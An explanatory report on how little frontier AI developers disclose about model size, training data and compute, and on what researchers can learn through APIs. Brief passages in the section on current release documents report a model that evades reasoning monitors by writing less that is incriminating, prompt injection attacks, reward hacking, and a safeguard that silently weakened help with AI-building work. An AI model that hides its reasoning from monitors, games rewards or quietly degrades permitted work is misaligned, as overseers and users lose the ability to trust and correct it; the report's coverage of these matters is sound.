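# What developers disclose about frontier language models, and how outsiders study them through an API

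## What a developer can disclose about a language model, and what an API shows

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible piece of text is to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek train these models and sell access to them. The most capable models at any time are called frontier models. Outsiders can use most of them only through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive replies. Developers publish system cards, long documents mainly about tests, risks and safeguards, but often say little about how they built the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset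 sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

### Parameters, layers and hidden dimension

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of one. It represents each token as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's list separately. Both parts multiply the list by large tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters, and they stay fixed while the model answers requests.

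Providers commonly keep a language model's number of layers, hidden dimension and parameter count secret. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that these three quantities together determine a model's running cost, memory needs and capability.

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many feed-forward parts side by side in each layer, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes, a total parameter count and a smaller active count. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives both, along with the rest of the design, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on two models of this type:

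| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 43 | 61 |
| Hidden dimension | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer | 257 | 385 |
| Experts used per token, in each layer | 7 | 7 |
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |

A reader can use these details to check the stated total number of parameters. *NITP* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses a common design for its own parameter counts, in which an expert consists of three tables of numbers, each *d* by the expert's internal width. For V4-Pro, *d* is 7,168 and the internal width is 3,072, so one expert holds 3 × 7,168 × 3,072, or about 66 million parameters. Multiplying by 385 experts per layer and 61 layers gives 1.55 trillion, nearly the whole of the stated total. The seven experts that handle a given token in each layer account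 for about 28 billion of the 49 billion active parameters. The rest are in attention and the other parts that every token passes through.

The total parameter count determines how much memory a server needs. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro's weights alone take up 1.6 terabytes. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, which affects speed and price. If a model is described only as having "a trillion parameters", readers can't tell whether that is the total or the active count, and for V4-Pro the total is more than thirty times the active count.

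### Training tokens and training compute

During training the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the true next token becomes more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good estimate:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

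The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2*N* operations. The model then runs backward, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that this backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, and that each costs about as much as the prediction did. That adds 4*N*. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, thus needs

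6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same calculation gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash. Using V4-Pro's total parameter count by mistake would give 3.2 × 10²⁶.

The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly the comparisons attention makes between tokens. The GPT-3 paper ignored them because they typically took less than 10% of the compute of the models it covered. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of several models component by component and also found little difference from 6*ND*. The omission matters more for very long texts, because the compute used by ordinary attention grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek began V4's training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, so the estimates above are rougher than they would be for a model trained only on short texts,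 but they should still be of the right order of magnitude.

### Pretraining and what follows it

DeepSeek used the 33 trillion tokens in its report for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue text of every kind. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. For V4, DeepSeek first made specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the outputs of all the specialists, a step called distillation.

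Compute for reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model generates its own training text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2*N* for the forward pass that generates each token, 2*N* for a reference model to score it, and the usual 6*N* to train on it, or about 10*N* per generated token. A developer that states only *N* and the number of pretraining tokens has therefore not disclosed its full training compute, and the amount left out grows with the length of post-training.

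### What the figures are good for

Parameter counts and token counts let outsiders tell whether a model scores higher because of a better method or because it is bigger. In DeepSeek's tests of its pretrained models, V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, scored 68.3 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while the older V3.2, with 37 billion, scored 65.5. V4-Flash scored higher on most of the tests, but on the mathematics test MATH it scored 57.4 to V3.2's 60.5. Without the sizes, a reader would see a modest improvement and miss that V4-Flash achieved it with about a third of the arithmetic per token.

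Training compute can be used to estimate cost and energy use. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for two dollars an hour. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs a little over 8 million dollars, excluding staff, failed runs and post-training. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates carbon emissions in a similar way, using parameter and token counts collected from the documentation of models on the sharing site Hugging Face. If a developer withholds these inputs, outsiders must estimate them first, and any error carries through to the result.

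Reproducing a model takes far more. DeepSeek's report gives the optimizer, the learning rates, the batch size and two methods used to keep training stable. Another laboratory could use any of these, but it would also need the training data, the code and the hardware to repeat the run. The weights (the trained parameters) are enough to repeat someone's experiment on a finished model.

### One request through an API

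Suppose a researcher's program sends a model the words "The capital of Australia is". The request includes this text and some settings, and goes to an endpoint, the address at which the provider serves a named model. Each message has a role. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, instructions with the role "system" or "developer" take precedence over those with the role "user". The company that builds a chat product on the API usually writes the system prompt, and the product's users do not see it.

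The provider can also add text, so a researcher who knows what the program sent may not know everything the model received. When a user selects V4's highest level of reasoning, an instruction beginning "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" is added before the system prompt. DeepSeek published that wording, but with closed models outsiders have to guess. The programmer's essay *what is reasoning* suggests that OpenAI's models receive a similar setting called "juice", because most of them will say how much juice they have. This is weak evidence, since a model's statements about its own settings can be wrong.

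The tokens then pass through the layers. At the top of the stack the model holds a list **h** of *d* numbers for the last token, and multiplies it by an output table **W** that has one row for each token in its vocabulary: **z** = **Wh**. The results are the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. (The vocabulary is much larger than *d*, and this mismatch is what allows outsiders to infer the hidden dimension from enough token probabilities.) The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

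$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature, τ, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If a vocabulary has three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at τ = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 2 they move closer together, to about 51%, 31% and 19%, and at τ = 0.5 "Canberra" rises to about 87%.

The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The draw is random, so two identical requests can produce different replies. Some APIs let the user limit the draw to the *k* most likely tokens (top-k), or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p).

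Hidden states and full sets of logits stay on the server. Some APIs return the log-probability of a token, which is the logarithm of *p*. In the example, this is about −0.41 for "Canberra" at τ = 1. Log-probabilities show how far apart two logits are, but not the logits themselves, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ellis and colleagues describe the typical commercial API as one that returns the log-probability of the chosen token but not of the alternatives. Practice varies by provider and by model. A working request in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* asks for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano, an older OpenAI model. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI. LossFunctionary found that Google's newer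 Interactions API has no field for log-probabilities, and a reply in the forum thread *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* called the omission intended.

APIs tend to show less of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and users cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model the guide covers. (By November 2026 OpenAI also listed GPT-6.2 models, which have their own guide.) Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also says to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the preceding version, says that temperature must be 1.0 or unset. Researchers therefore cannot flatten these models' output distributions or lower the temperature to make their answers nearly repeatable.

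Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that may run to tens of thousands of tokens and that the user never reads. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that these tokens are not visible through the API, although the company charges for them and reports their number. Anthropic returns either a summary or an empty field, plus an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the program must send back in later turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, so the "thinking" a researcher reads is not the text the model under study produced.

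The user receives the answer, some token counts, perhaps a summary of the reasoning and, for certain models, log-probabilities. The user can also time the reply, which a provider cannot easily prevent.

### The scale of release forms

An API is one of several ways to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Later classifications mostly refine this scale.

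Anyone can download, use and change the weights (trained parameters), training data and code of a fully open model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of outside experts, gives EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX as an example. An open-weight model is less open, since anyone can download its weights but the developer may withhold the training code and data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight models and warns against automatically calling such models open source for this reason.

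With API-only release, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The 2026 edition lists Claude 4 at this level and puts GPT-5 slightly nearer the open end, because its users could also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). Some models are available only to approved customers. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to organizations that have passed one of its verification programs, while Claude Fable 5.2, which the company says has the same capabilities, needs no approval. OpenAI's *Create a model response* has a field for access programs in cybersecurity, and what a request may use depends partly on the organization that sends it. Fully closed models are at the far end, and nobody outside the company can use them.

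The scale divides in two according to whether outsiders can download the weights. Through an API, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor requests and withdraw access, the three powers that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists in its account of such "structured access". Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible. This permanence worries risk managers, but it also lets experimenters return to exactly the same model years later.

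A model's place on this scale does not determine how much its developer has disclosed. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and layers, but cannot find the number of training tokens or the training data in them. A company could also publish all its training figures without releasing the weights. DeepSeek-V4 has two places on the scale because DeepSeek licenses the weights under the permissive MIT License and also sells access through an API with its own terms of service. On a downloaded copy, a researcher with enough hardware can write the entire prompt, set any temperature and read every logit.

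## How developers came to withhold model details

OpenAI published the parameter counts of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but did not publish GPT-4's in 2023. Google disclosed the size of PaLM but withheld that of its successor, PaLM 2. The companies' own documents show these changes, and their staff gave some of the reasons at the time.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had rated well. The company published these facts and a technical paper, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released a much smaller version for anyone to download.

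OpenAI called this an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It then released larger versions, with 345 million parameters in May and 774 million by August, and shared the full model early with partner institutions. Researchers at one of them, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full weights, nine months after the announcement, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

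### GPT-3: a detailed paper and an API without sizes

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI described eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave the number of layers, hidden dimension, batch size and learning rate of each. The largest, which it called GPT-3, has 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. OpenAI trained every model on 300 billion tokens and listed where they came from:

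| Source | Share of training | Passes through the source | Tokens available (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 60% | 0.44 | 410 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 |

Readers can check such figures only because OpenAI published them. Sixty percent of 300 billion tokens is 180 billion, or 0.44 passes through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For WebText2, the same calculation gives about 3.5 passes, not the 2.9 reported, a small inconsistency. The company also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. But even this paper left out some details, describing Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora".

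OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. When it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead. The revenue would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most organizations to run, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API. OpenAI could have kept the weights private for these reasons and still disclosed a model's size.

OpenAI's customers had to choose between models named ada, babbage, curie and davinci without knowing how large each one was. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, estimated the sizes from benchmark scores. In late 2022 OpenAI published a "Model index for researchers", which matched API names to the models in its papers. The forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* quotes its entries as 175 billion parameters for davinci, 6.7 billion for curie and 1 billion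 for babbage, with ada missing. OpenAI later reused the davinci name for davinci-002, which replaced both curie and the original davinci. Microsoft describes it as a "smaller, faster model" without giving its size.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard type of neural network for language, trained on data that included public internet text and material licensed from other companies, and fine-tuned using human feedback. It withheld all other information about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

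OpenAI used one graph in the report to show that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The graph plots prediction error against training compute, but OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see ratios but not amounts. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, tried to estimate GPT-4's size. Earlier scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and data, suggested about 17 trillion parameters. Assuming a mixture-of-experts design instead gave about 1.1 trillion.

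Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", as Kahn reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (2023). When Vincent asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, for *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He also told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but would matter more as models became capable of greater harm.

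### PaLM 2 and Gemini

Google followed two months later. It had disclosed that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but TechCrunch reported that the company gave no parameter count for PaLM 2 and few details of its training. Google said only that the new model was smaller than PaLM and cheaper to serve. CNBC then found a figure of 340 billion parameters in internal documents, and Google declined to comment. According to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*, CNBC also reported that Google had trained PaLM 2 on 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 780 billion for PaLM.

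If PaLM 2 is a dense model, these figures imply about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly three times PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴. Google accurately described PaLM 2 as smaller than PaLM, but a reader could easily have concluded that it also took fewer resources to train.

In *Gemini* (December 2023), Google gave parameter counts only for the two Nano models, which run on phones and have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. It described the larger Pro and Ultra models by what they were good for. It described the training data as "web documents, books, and code", along with images, audio and video, and the hardware for Ultra as "a large fleet" of its own chips. Google gave more detail about engineering, reporting for example that better recovery from hardware failures raised the share of time the largest training job spent on useful work from 85% to 97%.

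### What a competitor could learn

A rival that knows a model's parameter count can roughly estimate what the model costs to run. It might also need fewer trial runs to work out what size is worth paying for. But a company that knew GPT-4's size would still have needed the data, software and chips to train a similar model.

A list of data sources with their proportions is more useful to a competitor. Google chose Gemini's mixture by testing alternatives on smaller models, then gave more weight to specialized data towards the end of training. Publishing the mixture would have given competitors the results of those tests. A complete training recipe is more useful still, because it includes solutions to problems that a rival would otherwise have to discover during its own runs.

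There is some evidence that competitors use published research. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in early 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted on Slashdot. The Transformer came from Google. Dean said Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. By 2025, Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

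It is harder to tell how much secrecy protected GPT-4's lead. The model topped the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities for about a year, longer than any model since. OpenAI also withheld the size and training details of its later model o1, but o1 led for only a little over three months. Secrecy may have helped both models, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a long lead.

### What a malicious user could learn

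People need access to a model to write malware or propaganda with it, and knowing its parameter count doesn't help them. The weights are the most dangerous form of access because nobody can recall them once they are released. OpenAI distinguished between access and information in 2019, when it withheld GPT-2's weights, citing misuse, but published the model's size and the source of its data.

A training recipe is a more serious concern, since it could help a group build a dangerous model of its own. By the earlier estimate, the group would also need several million dollars to rent chips, which would deter most criminals but not a government or a company with little interest in safeguards. The risk from data lists falls in between. An attacker could use one to decide which websites to tamper with to try to influence a future model, though researchers could use the same list to look for dangerous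 material in the training data.

The safety argument is therefore much stronger for training methods than for size. Sutskever's argument was largely about releasing models; he told Vincent that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". But OpenAI could have published GPT-4's size and kept the weights private, as it had with GPT-3.

### Copyright and pricing

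Some critics suspected that OpenAI was also trying to avoid lawsuits. It had trained earlier GPT models on text from the web, much of it probably under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the company could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence is weak evidence of piracy, since company officers rarely give journalists such assurances.

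Meta's experience is better evidence that disclosure carries a legal risk. In its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA models, Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as one of its data sources. Authors who sued the company that summer relied on this statement in their complaint. In its paper on Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available online data. The sequence fits the critics' suspicion but doesn't establish why Meta changed its practice. Copyright could explain secrecy about data but not about parameter counts.

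Developers may keep model sizes secret to protect their pricing. Customers who knew a model's active parameter count could estimate what each request costs the provider and compare this with the price. They might also object if the provider switched to a smaller model at the same price. The evidence for this motive is thin. Google advertised PaLM 2's lower serving cost without giving its size, which shows that the company knew customers cared about the link between size and cost, but not that it hid the size to protect its margins. DeepSeek sells API access even though it publishes its models' total and active parameter counts.

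### The researchers' case

Researchers who don't know how a developer trained a model can misinterpret their own experiments. In 2022, some researchers noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave far more predictable answers than the original davinci. They called this "mode collapse" and speculated that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had caused it. OpenAI had been unclear about the model's training, and it later emerged that the company had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples of text, without using RLHF. A follow-up study, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF.

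Comparing models also requires knowing their sizes, and when developers don't state them, wrong figures can enter the literature. The forum thread about the model index mentions a research paper that gave curie 13 billion parameters, about twice the number in the index. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) calls the architecture of ChatGPT-3.5 undisclosed, yet lists it as having 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. Those are the published figures for GPT-3, and OpenAI never confirmed that they apply to the later model. Using such numbers to study how performance grows with size may give the wrong answer. ESIIL's *Available Models*, a guide for scientists, rates models by how much their developers disclose and advises treating some as black-box services.

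Other critics worried about accountability. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, the creator of the programming tool PyTorch Lightning, accepted that OpenAI had a right to keep business secrets, but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, thought OpenAI's safety reasons were good but objected to individual companies making these decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger role.

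Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in the argument that more people studying models would make them safer, but replied that OpenAI already gave some academic institutions access to its systems. This answers part of the complaint, because researchers with access can test how a model behaves. They still can't learn from that access whether a test question was in the training data or which stage of training produced a result. The GPT-4 report goes further by promising to inform selected third parties, but OpenAI chooses them, and what they learn may not reach anyone else.

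### The return of open weights

While OpenAI and Google were disclosing less, Meta made powerful models available for download. It offered the first LLaMA weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online weeks before GPT-4 came out. Meta then released Llama 2 publicly. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, it reported that the largest model had 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, and that it had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula 6*ND* gives the same total. Meta described the training data much less precisely than in its first LLaMA paper.

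DeepSeek put more pressure on OpenAI by releasing strong models along with their weights and detailed technical reports. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead and that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told the magazine that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

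In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the model card, the larger model has 36 layers, each with 128 experts, four of which process any given token. It has about 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. Publishing the architecture revealed little extra, since anyone can determine it from the weights. OpenAI did not publish the training data, which it described as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

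OpenAI still withheld details about its strongest models after the release, launching GPT-5 two days later without stating the model's size. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) observes that GPT-3 had a single long research paper, whereas information about OpenAI's recent models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages.

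## What release documents say today

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card as long as a short book. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence: the model "was trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. The next paragraph, on reinforcement learning, would fit any of OpenAI's reasoning models. The card gives no parameter count, token count or architecture description, and most of its pages are about safety tests.

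OpenAI was much more specific about the tests. It rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that the share of prompt injection attacks its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI also disclosed that monitors that read the model's reasoning catch less than they did with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because GPT-6 Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to write anything incriminating.

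Some of these details affect experiments on the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more often when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, so two researchers who send the same question may get different answers. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests on the model without the product's filters. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings and capability at the highest, so the two sets of scores apply to different configurations of the model.

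OpenAI also revises its cards after release. It changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September, once to correct scores on the medical test HealthBench after finding a misconfiguration. The scores a card gives for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. Anyone who quotes a score from a card should therefore also give the card's date.

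Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, disclosed a safeguard that outsiders would have struggled to discover. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the safeguard at first made Fable 5 give weaker help with requests related to building highly capable AI, such as designing a pretraining pipeline, and users got no notice of it. The card listed changing the prompt, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal lists of numbers in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small part of the model as possible methods. Anthropic has since modified the safeguard. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on such tasks before the change could easily have mistaken the safeguard for a limit of the model.

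The same article lists Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic has updated the model twice since, to Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and states that the model produces text up to 30% faster than the previous version. Outsiders can use such figures to roughly estimate a model's size.

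Google published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training in about a page, in a chapter on reducing risks. Its assessment of severe risks runs from page 13 to at least page 90 and includes weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model.

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 is mainly about how the company built the model. The table compares the report with what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about two of their models.

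| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Architecture | 61 layers, 385 experts in each, hidden dimension 7,168 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Amount of training text | 33 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | Not in the system card |
| Pretraining compute | About 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the figures above | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

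The 10-trillion-token figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a form OpenAI filled in for the European Union, not from the system card.

### Stock phrases about training data

Anthropic described Fable 5's training data as a "proprietary mix" that included synthetic data, which other models had generated, as well as public and private datasets and "publicly available information" from the internet. The company uses much the same wording for each release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newest card by a writer who has covered many of them, discusses the training description under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

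Anthropic commits to very little in this description of its training data. A text is "publicly available" if people can get it, even if the author never agreed to its use or the copy is unlawful, as with a pirated book on an open website. The "private datasets" might be ones that Anthropic bought, licensed or collected itself. The word "proprietary" indicates that Anthropic regards the proportions as a business secret. It is hard to think of a source that would contradict the description if it were found in the training data.

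For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still named kinds of sources, including the public internet and its partners. For GPT-6 Astra, it shortened this description to "diverse datasets", a phrase that rules out no kind of data. Its remaining commitment is about filtering, but it did not say how much personal information it removed or how much is left. Google DeepMind (2025) described the data for Gemini 2.5 Pro as "a large-scale, diverse collection of data". By contrast, OpenAI's table for GPT-3 was precise enough for a reader to find an inconsistency in it.

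### OpenAI's summary for the European Union

OpenAI is more specific in the summary of training content that European law requires, which it completed the day before releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also stated that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned or modified version of an earlier model, so researchers can rule out further post-training of GPT-5.6 as the explanation for differences between the two.

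Developers report the amount of text on the form by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The top one has no upper limit, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as 300 trillion. The figure is also for the size of the data, which is smaller than the number of tokens processed if the model goes through some texts several times. For 10 trillion tokens, the formula 6*ND* gives 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per active parameter, but an outsider can't calculate the total without knowing the number of active parameters.

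OpenAI named one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, its own GPTBot. Asked on the form for a summary of the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, but named no domains. When asked whether it had made commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" instead of "Yes" or "No" and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

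OpenAI did not train GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with that model, but it may have used their conversations in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, unless they opted out. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized models, some from other companies. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. If researchers find that GPT-6 Astra shares a habit with its predecessors, one possible explanation is that it was trained partly on text they generated.

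OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. This date differs from a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has little information about world events, because the August data may have been a small set of post-training examples. In its report on Gemini 2.5, Google gave January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of its newest models. OpenAI's dates for crawled material run from about March 2013 to May 2026, starting more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015. Perhaps OpenAI obtained older pages from somebody else's crawl, but the summary contains no explanation.

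Website owners can check OpenAI's statement that it designed its crawler, GPTBot, to obey robots.txt, the file in which they list pages that crawlers should not visit. Their server logs show whether GPTBot has requested those pages. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's statement that it used the US government's list of notorious piracy sites as a signal when filtering, because they don't know which sites OpenAI excluded.

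### Details disclosed piecemeal

Google described the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts models but gave no sizes. Readers can't tell from that label what share of a model's parameters is active for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters per token, while Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in 2023, uses about 28%. If an outsider learned that a Gemini model had a trillion total parameters, those ratios would put the active count anywhere from 30 billion to 280 billion, and estimates of training compute would vary by the same factor.

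Some of Google's model cards only refer readers to other cards for some details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that the company was including more essential information than before and hoped that details about the training dataset would help developers. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training dataset and data processing. It discloses that the newer model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, but not what changed in training.

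Executives sometimes state a model's size in public. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, told the investor Ron Baron in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. He later said that Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion. Researchers can use these numbers to test methods of estimating model size.

Musk presumably meant total parameters, since running 3 trillion parameters for every token would be extremely expensive, but the active counts are unknown. Nobody outside the company can check the numbers without the weights, and the figure for Grok 5 was a plan, which xAI could change. An executive may also exaggerate a model's size to impress investors, though this is less of a concern for Grok 4.5, because Musk said it was half the size of its predecessor. If his figures are right, a higher version number does not always mean a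 larger model.

Google disclosed a training mistake when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was small and "not part of any production model", according to a passage of the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

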